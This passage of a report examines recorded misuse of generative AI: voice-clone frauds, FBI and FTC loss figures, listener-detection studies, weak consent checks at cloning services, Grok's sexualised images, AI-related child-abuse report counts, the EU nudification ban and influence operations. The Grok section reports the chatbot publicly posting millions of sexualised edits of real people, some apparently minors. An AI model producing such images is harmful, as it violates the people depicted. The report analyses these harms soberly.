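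| Hong Kong merchant, January 2025 | HK$145 million | Voice messages, apparently from a hijacked account | Police thought it likely | Unknown |
| Massimo Moratti, February 2025 | About €1 million, most of it later blocked | Phone | The victims' complaints | Unknown |
| Marco Rubio's impostor, June 2025 | None reported | Text messages and voicemail | A State Department cable | Unknown |

#### The British energy firm

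In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he sent the money, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

The newspaper learned of the case from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name its client. Packet Storm's *Forget email* reported that the insurer believed the caller had used commercially available voice software, but the insurer did not identify a product. It also said the victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. This is evidence of a good imitation, but a talented human mimic could have produced one too. Nobody appears to have published a recording that others could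 test.

The evidence for the theft is good, since an insurer has little reason to invent one. The use of AI is plausible but much less certain, even though people often cite the case as the first fraud committed with a cloned voice.

#### The Biden robocall

The fake call from President Biden is much better documented because the organiser admitted to it and investigators obtained his emails. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script urging Democrats in New Hampshire to skip the state's presidential primary and "save your vote for the November election". He emailed it to a street magician he knew on the morning of 20 January 2024. The magician sent back two versions in Biden's voice 76 minutes later and received $150 for the work, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) issued by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks.

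The next evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls with the message. Kramer had chosen a caller ID that showed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign for Biden and knew nothing about the calls.

This is the only case in the table where the tool is known. The magician told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, and Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, reached the same conclusion by analysing the audio.

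The legal consequences were mixed:

- On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover voices generated by AI. Such calls generally require the recipient's consent. The ruling applies to people who make calls, and it placed no duties on companies that sell cloning software.
- In August the telephone company Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.
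- In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. That offence does not depend on what a caller says, so the FCC could have fined him even if a human mimic had recorded the message.
- In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate, according to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.
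- In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing anything similar nationwide.

Kramer lost the civil case by default because he did not appear in court. A recommendation filed a month earlier in the U.S. District Court (2025) was to rule for the voters on all four of their claims but issue a different ban from the one they had proposed. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the damages or the fine (Insurance Journal, 2025).

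Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. Whatever his motive, he showed that someone could get a passable clone of the president's voice for $150 in just over an hour. But he took no money from the people he called, and Biden won the primary anyway as a write-in candidate, so the robocall is poor evidence of how much harm voice cloning did.

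#### Arup and the Hong Kong merchant

The largest known loss involved video as well as voices. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in London. The employee was suspicious at first but joined a video meeting with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Arup told Fortune (2024) that "fake voices and images were used".

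Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the meeting video in advance from public clips of the officer, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The fake officer gave instructions, then the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further orders by text message. The employee never had a conversation with the imitation, so the fraudsters did not need software that could clone a voice or face live.

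We can't tell how much the voices contributed to the Arup fraud. A silent video would presumably have failed, but a phone call might have failed too, since seeing familiar colleagues apparently overcame the employee's doubts. The case therefore belongs in a count of deepfake fraud, but its losses shouldn't be used to estimate losses to voice cloning alone.

A year later, a Hong Kong merchant lost almost as much to a scam that apparently used no video. He was negotiating on WhatsApp to buy cryptocurrency-mining equipment when he received voice messages that seemed to come from the seller's financial manager. As instructed, he sent about HK$145 million (roughly $19 million) in three transfers. The manager had earlier opened a fake WhatsApp page on a laptop, which probably let the fraudsters take over the account, according to the Bangkok Post's *Hong Kongers lose B870m to scams in a week, AI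 voice-cloning used*.

Police said the fraudsters had "likely" used AI to imitate the manager. If so, this is the largest loss in the table to a voice-only imitation. But the messages came from an account the merchant already trusted, during a real negotiation. Voice cloning may have only added reassurance to a fraud that depended mainly on a stolen account.

#### Ministers and officials

In February 2025 someone using the name and apparently the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked rich Italians for money to free hostages in the Middle East. The targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and the families behind the drug company Menarini and the gunmaker Beretta. Only Massimo Moratti, an oil magnate and former president of the football club Inter Milan, paid, according to ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025). Prosecutors found and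 froze nearly €1 million of his money in a Dutch bank account, LaPresse (2025) reported. ANSA described the use of an AI-generated voice as an allegation.

The FBI warned in May 2025 that people were impersonating senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. It first dated the campaign to April of that year, but the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published in December, dated it to 2023 or earlier. Most contacts began with a text message and moved quickly to an encrypted app such as Signal. The impostors then asked for passport copies, introductions, money or a code that would give them the victim's contact list.

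Someone impersonating Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened a Signal account in mid-June 2025 and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). That spring, contacts of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also heard a voice like hers. The evidence that AI was used is weaker in that case, because The Wall Street Journal reported only that AI may have generated the voice.

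None of the published accounts identifies the software used to make these voices. This matters for judging release decisions because a fraudster could have used a paid service, a free download or an older program. The robocall is the only well-documented case we can trace to a particular developer.

Some attempts failed. In July 2024 a manager at Ferrari received a call from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. When the manager asked which book Vigna had recently recommended to him, the caller hung up. Fortune (2024) also mentioned a failed attempt on the advertising company WPP that used a fake of its chief executive on a video call. Newspapers report the most dramatic attempts and companies often keep quiet about their losses, so we can't tell from a list of cases how often such calls succeed.

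### The FBI's count for 2025

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893.3 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. They accounted for 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

This edition of the FBI report was the first to count AI-related losses (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), so there is no earlier figure for calculating a trend.

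| Kind of crime | All losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share of the category | Share of all AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632.0 million | 7.3% | 70.7% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% | 2.1% |
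| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893.3 million | 4.3% | 100% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money by posing as a manager or supplier, often from a hijacked email account. The FBI also includes frauds by phone and video, so the British energy firm and Arup cases would both fit. In 2025 the FBI received only 135 such complaints that mentioned AI. Arup's loss in Hong Kong was about 85 per cent as large as the combined losses in those complaints, so one big case could change the total substantially from one year to the next.

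Distress scams, also called grandparent scams, are the crime people most associate with cloned voices. The FBI reports losses of just over $5 million from them, about 0.6 per cent of the AI-related losses and roughly one dollar in every 4,000 lost to internet crime.

#### What the figures leave uncertain

Even this small figure may overstate losses to voice cloning. The FBI gives it in a paragraph on AI, right after explaining that distress scams can use cloned voices, but does not say whether it covers only complaints that mentioned AI. If it includes every distress scam reported that year, the amount lost to scams that cloned a relative's voice would be lower.

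The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence, and does not claim to have established how the criminals worked. The count therefore misses people who were fooled by a clone and never realised it, because they would not mention AI. It may also include cases in which AI was only the bait, such as a fake investment in an "AI trading system", and nobody knows which error is larger.

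The FBI writes that the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses demonstrates that many victims do not realise the extent to which AI may be involved. That may be true, but we would see the same gap if most investment fraud did not use AI.

The categories also mix different kinds of output. An investment scam might use a chatbot to write thousands of messages, a fake video of a celebrity, or both. Under business email compromise, the FBI mentions chatbots that write convincing emails before voice cloning. It also describes job applicants who seem to disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to gain access to a company's network. These applicants may not be copying anyone in particular. The FBI does not publish a total for voice cloning in any of these categories.

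The FBI's figures for AI-related crime are also inconsistent. Every complaint has exactly one crime type, so the rows should add up to the totals. They come to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which is 8,868 complaints and $94.8 million too low. The number of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency also differs between tables, at 7,623 in one and 8,712 in another. The FBI does not explain either discrepancy. The rows leave out 40 per cent of the complaints but only 11 per cent of the losses, so the breakdown of losses by crime type is probably roughly right.

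Even if every AI-related complaint about business email compromise, confidence fraud and government impersonation involved a cloned voice, those losses would total only $56 million, or 0.3 per cent of everything lost to internet crime. The total for voice cloning could be higher, because this figure leaves out celebrity voices in investment scams and clones that nobody noticed. But even if victims reported only a tenth of the money they lost to scams that cloned a relative's voice, the actual losses from those scams would be about $50 million, which is small next to other online fraud.

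The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-related complaints, compared with $20,699 in all complaints. The AI-related average is higher mainly because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up so much of the total. The difference therefore does not show that AI makes fraud more profitable.

People aged 60 and over lost $352 million to AI-related fraud, 39 per cent of the total. They accounted for a similar share of losses to internet crime in general, 37 per cent, so there is no sign in these figures that AI-related fraud falls unusually heavily on older people.

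### Other official figures

In imposter scams, someone pretends to be a trusted person, business or official. People reported losing $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency. The FTC's figure for 2024 was $2.95 billion.

This rise happened while voice cloning was becoming cheap, but little evidence connects the two. The scams arrived by text, email and social media as well as by phone. Some of the costliest began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuaded people to move their money to "protect" it. A fraudster posing as a bank employee does not need to copy anyone's voice, because the customer does not know what the employee sounds like.

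The FTC found that 38 per cent of people who reported fraud in 2024 had lost money, up from 27 per cent in 2023, while the number of reports stayed about the same. More convincing fakes could have caused the increase, but so could better-organised criminals or a change in who reports fraud. The FTC put total fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The FTC's database also includes complaints made to the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

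Hong Kong police began counting deepfake fraud separately in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024, none of which relied on voice alone. In the first, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans in other people's names. The second was the fraud against Arup. In the third, an employee of a trading company lost nearly HK$4 million after a video meeting with a fake financial officer.

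The police had also found 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities online, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. The merchant lost HK$145 million later, in the city's largest single fraud of the first nine months of 2025, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. That was about 2.6 per cent of the HK$5.64 billion lost to fraud there in that period. The number of fraud cases rose by only 0.1 per cent from the year before, so there was no general surge in fraud as cloning tools spread.

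Such counts may be hard to continue. In 2026 the Hong Kong Government told a legislator that police kept no separate figures for blackmail involving AI, because AI is a tool for committing the crime, not a category of crime. This is reasonable for a police force, but it means official statistics often don't show how a particular technology is used in crime.

In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore joined a video meeting about a supposed company restructuring after receiving a WhatsApp message from a fake chief financial officer. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and held more than US$499,000 of the stolen money, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). As in Moratti's case, quick cooperation between countries helped the victim more than any method of recognising fakes.

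### Surveys and commercial estimates

Surveys suggest that voice-clone fraud is much more common than official counts indicate. McAfee, which sells security software, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries for *The Artificial Imposter* (2023). One in ten said they had received a scam call with a cloned voice, and another 15 per cent said someone they knew had. Starling Bank surveyed just over 3,000 British adults in 2024 and found that 28 per cent believed such a scam had targeted them in the past year.

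If Starling's figure applied to every adult in Britain, it would mean about 15 million people in a single year. Most of them would not have lost money, and many victims of fraud never tell the police, so a survey should find more cases than an official count. But a gap this large also reflects how people answer the question. Someone who receives a strange call usually cannot know whether a computer produced the voice, and a survey that mentions voice cloning can lead them to remember the voice as a clone.

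The surveys are more useful as evidence of awareness. In 2017, Lyrebird predicted that a public cloning service would quickly teach everybody to distrust recordings. Seven years later, when several such services were on sale, 46 per cent of the British adults in Starling's survey did not know that voice-clone scams existed.

Companies that sell fraud detection also publish estimates, often as growth rates. Pindrop reported in 2025 that deepfake fraud attempts had risen by more than 1,300 per cent in a year. Its figures come from calls to its own customers, such as banks and insurers, and cover attempts, not losses. A large percentage increase can also come from a very small initial number of cases. The Hong Kong legislator who asked about deepfakes in 2024 cited a study that found a tenfold increase in such scams in the city. The police there had recorded three cases in total. The study and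 the police may have counted different things, since a company can log thousands of rejected identity checks that are never reported to the police.

Companies such as Pindrop may well detect a real increase before governments do, because they analyse the calls themselves. But they have an interest in making the threat look large, and outsiders usually can't check their data. Their figures justify collecting independent evidence, but they don't reliably measure how much people have lost.

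### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

Experiments provide firmer evidence than the fraud statistics because the researchers know which voices are fake. They also help explain why victims' reports are unreliable.

In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played 529 people real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. The listeners identified 73 per cent of the fakes. They did about equally well in both languages, and hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand helped only slightly.

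Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested newer clones, made with ElevenLabs, in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*. When people heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or synthetic, they recognised synthetic voices only about 60 per cent of the time. The first result matters more for impersonation, where a fraudster has to sound like a particular person, while the second applies to any use of a fake voice.

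In *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues compared clones of real people's voices with invented synthetic voices. Listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones to be human, against 62 per cent of real voices and 41 per cent of the invented ones. The researchers made the clones with a commercial service and a few minutes of recordings of each speaker.

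Listeners recognised 73 per cent of clones or other fakes in the oldest experiment, about 60 per cent in the next and 42 per cent in the latest. Cloning improved over this time, but the experiments differed in their recordings, questions and listeners, so the size of the drop means little. The comparison between real voices and clones within the experiment by Lavan and colleagues is more informative. Listeners accepted both as real at nearly the same rate, so they could barely tell them apart.

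The experiments differ from real fraud in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. The participants knew that some voices were fake and could concentrate on listening, whereas a frightened parent on a bad phone line has neither advantage. But the participants were listening to strangers. A mother knows how her son talks, including the words he would never use, and may notice something a stranger would miss. A fraudster can avoid this by keeping the call short, adding crying or background noise, or handing the phone to a supposed lawyer.

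Checking the caller's identity some other way is therefore safer than listening more closely. The FBI recommends both. It tells people to pay attention to tone and word choice, but warns that a clone can sound "nearly identical" to the real person. It also suggests that families agree on a secret word and that people call back on a number they already have. The manager at Ferrari tested the caller's identity by asking about the book, which worked without his having to decide whether the voice was real.

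### Consumer Reports' test of cloning services

In *AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the American product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports examined the safeguards of six companies that sold voice cloning. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio, as a fraudster would, and checked what each company did to confirm that the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

The researchers easily cloned voices with four of the six services, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These companies had no technical means of checking consent for these clones. Users only had to confirm, typically by ticking a box, that they had the right to copy the voice.

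Descript and Resemble AI made it harder to clone a voice without the speaker's consent. Descript asked the speaker to read out a statement of consent and built the clone from that recording. Resemble AI required users to record the audio for a first clone in real time, so they couldn't upload a clip from the internet. Someone might still try to play a recording into the microphone, but the extra step would probably deter people who wanted a quick clone.

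Companies also differed in how much they knew about their customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript let people open an account with only a name or an email address, which makes abusers hard to trace. ElevenLabs started requiring payment for cloning after the abuse that followed its launch in 2023, but the magician still cloned Biden's voice a year later. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs suspended the account within days of the robocall, but thousands of people had already received the message.

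Consumer Reports tested only six services, and it measured how easily someone could make a clone without permission, not how often people did so. The results show that requiring a recorded consent statement was practical for a small company in 2025, since Descript already did it. Microsoft had required something similar since 2021. The four companies with the weakest checks therefore can't argue that nothing better was available, but they could reasonably answer that a stricter check would send determined fraudsters to free models that run on their own computers.

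## Recorded misuse of text and image generators

Recorded abuse of image generators is much more extensive than that of voice generators, and mostly involves making sexual pictures of women and girls. The record for text generators is harder to interpret, because readers rarely recognise machine-written text and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells a text generator. Researchers and hotlines have counted videos, pictures, reports and banned networks of accounts. Nobody can convert these counts into the dollar losses that the FBI reports for AI-related crime, so each has to be considered separately.

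### Sexual images of adults

In the summer of 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues reported in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) that 96 per cent were pornographic. On the five largest deepfake pornography sites, all the subjects were women, and 99 per cent worked in entertainment. Four of these sites had received 134 million views between them.

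The 96 per cent figure covers only the videos that Deeptrace could find, and its method probably pushed the figure up. The company searched Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn website" and counted every video on the sites that came up. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about the subject, so it counted only channels that specialised in making deepfakes. It therefore missed harmless deepfakes by people who posted one or two, as well as anything shared privately. Two of the pornography sites may also have included videos edited without AI.

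Deeptrace counted only videos, so its total leaves out the output of DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creators launched it on 23 June 2019. Four days later the technology site Motherboard criticised it, and visitors overwhelmed the app's website. The creators then said they would release no further versions because "the world is not ready for DeepNude". Other people had already copied the software and kept distributing it, and in July the creators sold it through an online marketplace after asking for $30,000. Their listing claimed 95,464 active users in June, a figure they had reason to exaggerate. At the time, OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 over abuses it had only predicted.

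Some of the damage from deepfakes comes from people suspecting that real videos are fake, and a count of fake videos leaves these cases out. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had not appeared in public for months, and the government released a video of him giving a New Year's address. He looked odd, and a politician called the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysts later found no sign of manipulation. The government said Bongo had suffered a stroke.

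#### The Grok images

The largest recorded abuse of an image generator began in the last days of 2025. Users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photo of a woman so that she appeared in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days that followed, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

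Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual: Conger and colleagues for the New York Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023; and the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
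| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The groups disagree mainly because they counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total of 3 million includes many bikini pictures as well as more explicit ones.

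An entry in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later applied that number, about 3 million, to "non-consensual sexualized images" (OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026)). The campaign group that produced the number had not looked at the original photos or the requests and had not determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Many victims plainly had not agreed, and some objected publicly, but some users, including Musk, were altering pictures of themselves.

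The estimate for children is the least certain. The campaign group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could add to the uncertainty. AI Forensics found that 2 per cent of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, about four times the campaign group's rate, but it used a Google model to judge age and did not limit this figure to sexual images.

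Even the lowest estimate is very large compared with the 43,000 sexual deepfake videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted at its peak in 2023. Software for undressing people in photos had existed since DeepNude, but Grok was free and easy to use, and millions of people already had X open. Those differences mattered more than whether the capability was new, so a simple calculation of marginal risk might have underestimated how much harm one more image editor would add.

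X responded much as ElevenLabs had when people abused its voice-cloning service in 2023. On 8 January it limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users, and the number of images the account produced fell sharply. The following week X said it would stop the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. We know which tool made the images posted on X because they came from Grok's own account, whereas the tool is known in hardly any of the frauds committed with imitation voices.

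### Child sexual abuse material

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit to which technology companies report child sexual abuse material, says it received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with AI-generated abuse images, so the totals are a misleading measure of how much such material has increased.

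NCMEC's reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for different reasons. Amazon compared the data it used to train its AI models with a database of known abuse images. Each time the software found a match, Amazon filed a report and ticked the box. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times wrote that AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet", and the press release for a US Senate bill cited its article.

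In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University who had been puzzled by the numbers for months, calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78 per cent of the reports in that half-year involved no AI-generated abuse material. Many involved no abuse material at all, because Amazon had deliberately set its software to flag even loose matches. Amazon said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

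NCMEC broke down the full year's reports in March 2026, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions, with no information anyone could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without written prompts | Over 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI that NCMEC could not determine | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and prompts | Over 30,000 |
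| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

Reports of people who had generated or possessed such material made up about 0.5 per cent of the headline figure. Adding reports of people who altered abuse files or tried to generate new ones brings the total to over 180,000, or about 12 per cent. Some of these may be attempts that a company's filter blocked, so a careful company could file more reports than a careless one.

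In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and has it removed, assessed 449,298 images as showing child sexual abuse. Of these, 4,586 (1 per cent) were AI-generated, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the AI-generated images.

The IWF's figures for growth depend heavily on what it counted:

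- The number of reports containing realistic AI-generated material rose by 154 per cent, from 193 to 491 (IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026)).
- The number of AI-generated images and videos together rose by 14 per cent, to 8,029 (IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026)).
- The number of AI-generated videos rose by 26,362 per cent, from 13 to 3,440 (IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026)).

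All three increases are for the same year. The last two together imply that the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000. The most alarming percentage is measured from only 13 videos, but the change was real because people who had been making pictures became able to make realistic films.

The charity found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. In those six months, British children made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

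The IWF's count of AI-generated images probably misses more than it used to. Its analysts once recognised many of these images by their glossy, airbrushed look. In 2025 they also saw some that were grainy and badly lit, like the real photographs they assess every day. If analysts mistake such an image for a photograph, they still have it removed, but it is not counted as AI-generated.

### The European ban

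On 2 December 2026 a European Union ban on "nudification" apps began to apply (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). It prohibits AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

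Few general-purpose image generators are designed to undress people, so the rule for systems with other purposes matters most. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a developer may not put such a system on the market if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The preamble lists possible steps, including cleaning the training data, filtering output and watching for abuse.

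Developers can publish weights under the rules, but their safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". What counts as a reasonable repair depends partly on how the developer released the system. A filter with settings that users could easily change, like the one supplied with Stable Diffusion, would probably not be enough. A developer may have a better defence if someone retrains a model to remove its built-in protections.

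The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly nude people if their intimate parts are hidden and they are not engaged in explicit activity. Many of the bikini pictures in the estimates for Grok would therefore fall outside it, although they may break other laws. The ban covers sexual audio in a real person's voice, but not the use of cloned voices for fraud, which is a far more common worry.

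### The text abuses predicted in 2019

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it worried about fake news, spam, phishing and automated social media posts. People have since used text generators for all of these, but that doesn't show whether the generators made the abuses more effective or only cheaper to carry out.

#### Fake news and spam

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collects 191 cases of misuse that journalists and others reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind or other parts of Google, found that people often generated false or worthless text for money. Small companies and individuals filled websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising revenue, and sold generated books, including travel guides, on Amazon. The articles fit two of OpenAI's predictions, since they are both unreliable news and a form of spam.

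Political uses of generated text were less common in the collection than political uses of generated images. In one text case, consultants to a Philadelphia sheriff generated fake, favourable news stories for her campaign website. But most recorded attempts to influence public opinion used emotive images of subjects such as war and urban decay. Much of the 2019 debate about GPT-2 concerned convincing fake articles, but fake photographs turned out to be at least as useful for provoking a quick reaction.

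In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described an operation, apparently in the Philippines, that posted large numbers of spam comments. This is close to the astroturfing that Eric Zelikman had expected from GPT-2.

#### Phishing and scams

Controlled experiments show that text generators can write effective phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They sent emails to 101 people and recorded who clicked the link in them. Generic phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click. Emails that an AI system wrote after researching the recipient online got 54 per cent, the same as emails written by human experts.

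The difference between 12 and 54 per cent comes mainly from tailoring the email to the recipient, which human experts did equally well. The AI system's advantage is that it researches and writes each email at very little cost, so a criminal can send everyone the kind of email that used to be worth writing only for rich targets. Each group had only about 25 people, so the percentages are rough.

OpenAI has found criminals using ChatGPT in "pig butchering" scams, in which fraudsters befriend a victim, often over weeks, before proposing a fake investment. One network targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), such groups used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. This helps fraudsters,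 but it improves only one step of a long deception, and the victims' losses cannot all be attributed to it.

Nobody knows how many phishing emails were written by AI. Official complaints probably undercount AI-written text more than AI-generated voices, because victims have no reason to suspect AI when an email is in fluent English, but may well suspect it when a relative's voice sounds strange.

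#### Influence campaigns

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024 (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). The total includes scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. It depends on how many cases the company investigated and chose to publish, and does not measure how many people the networks deceived.

In October 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts behind two further campaigns, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In the first, Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America that claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says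 it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, these employees did real research, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their work rather than AI-generated.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, though they also used it to fake leaked documents. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far such operations spread, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The rating covers the whole campaign, including its human staff's work, so it does not show how much harm the text generator did. The operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories (Huo, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). They had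 a reason to exaggerate to their superior, but some of the stories spread far enough to draw official denials.

The Iranian campaign relied more on generated text. Its operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. The articles reached readers because editors accepted them. The operators also posted AI-written comments directly on social media, but these attracted little attention.

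Other campaigns also struggled to find an audience. OpenAI found a network linked to China that tried to stir up concern about American data centres, but saw "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity" (OpenAI, 2026). Another group asked ChatGPT for code to manage accounts on several platforms, and for help tidying spreadsheets and polishing its work reports (OpenAI, *June 2026 Threat Report*, 2026).

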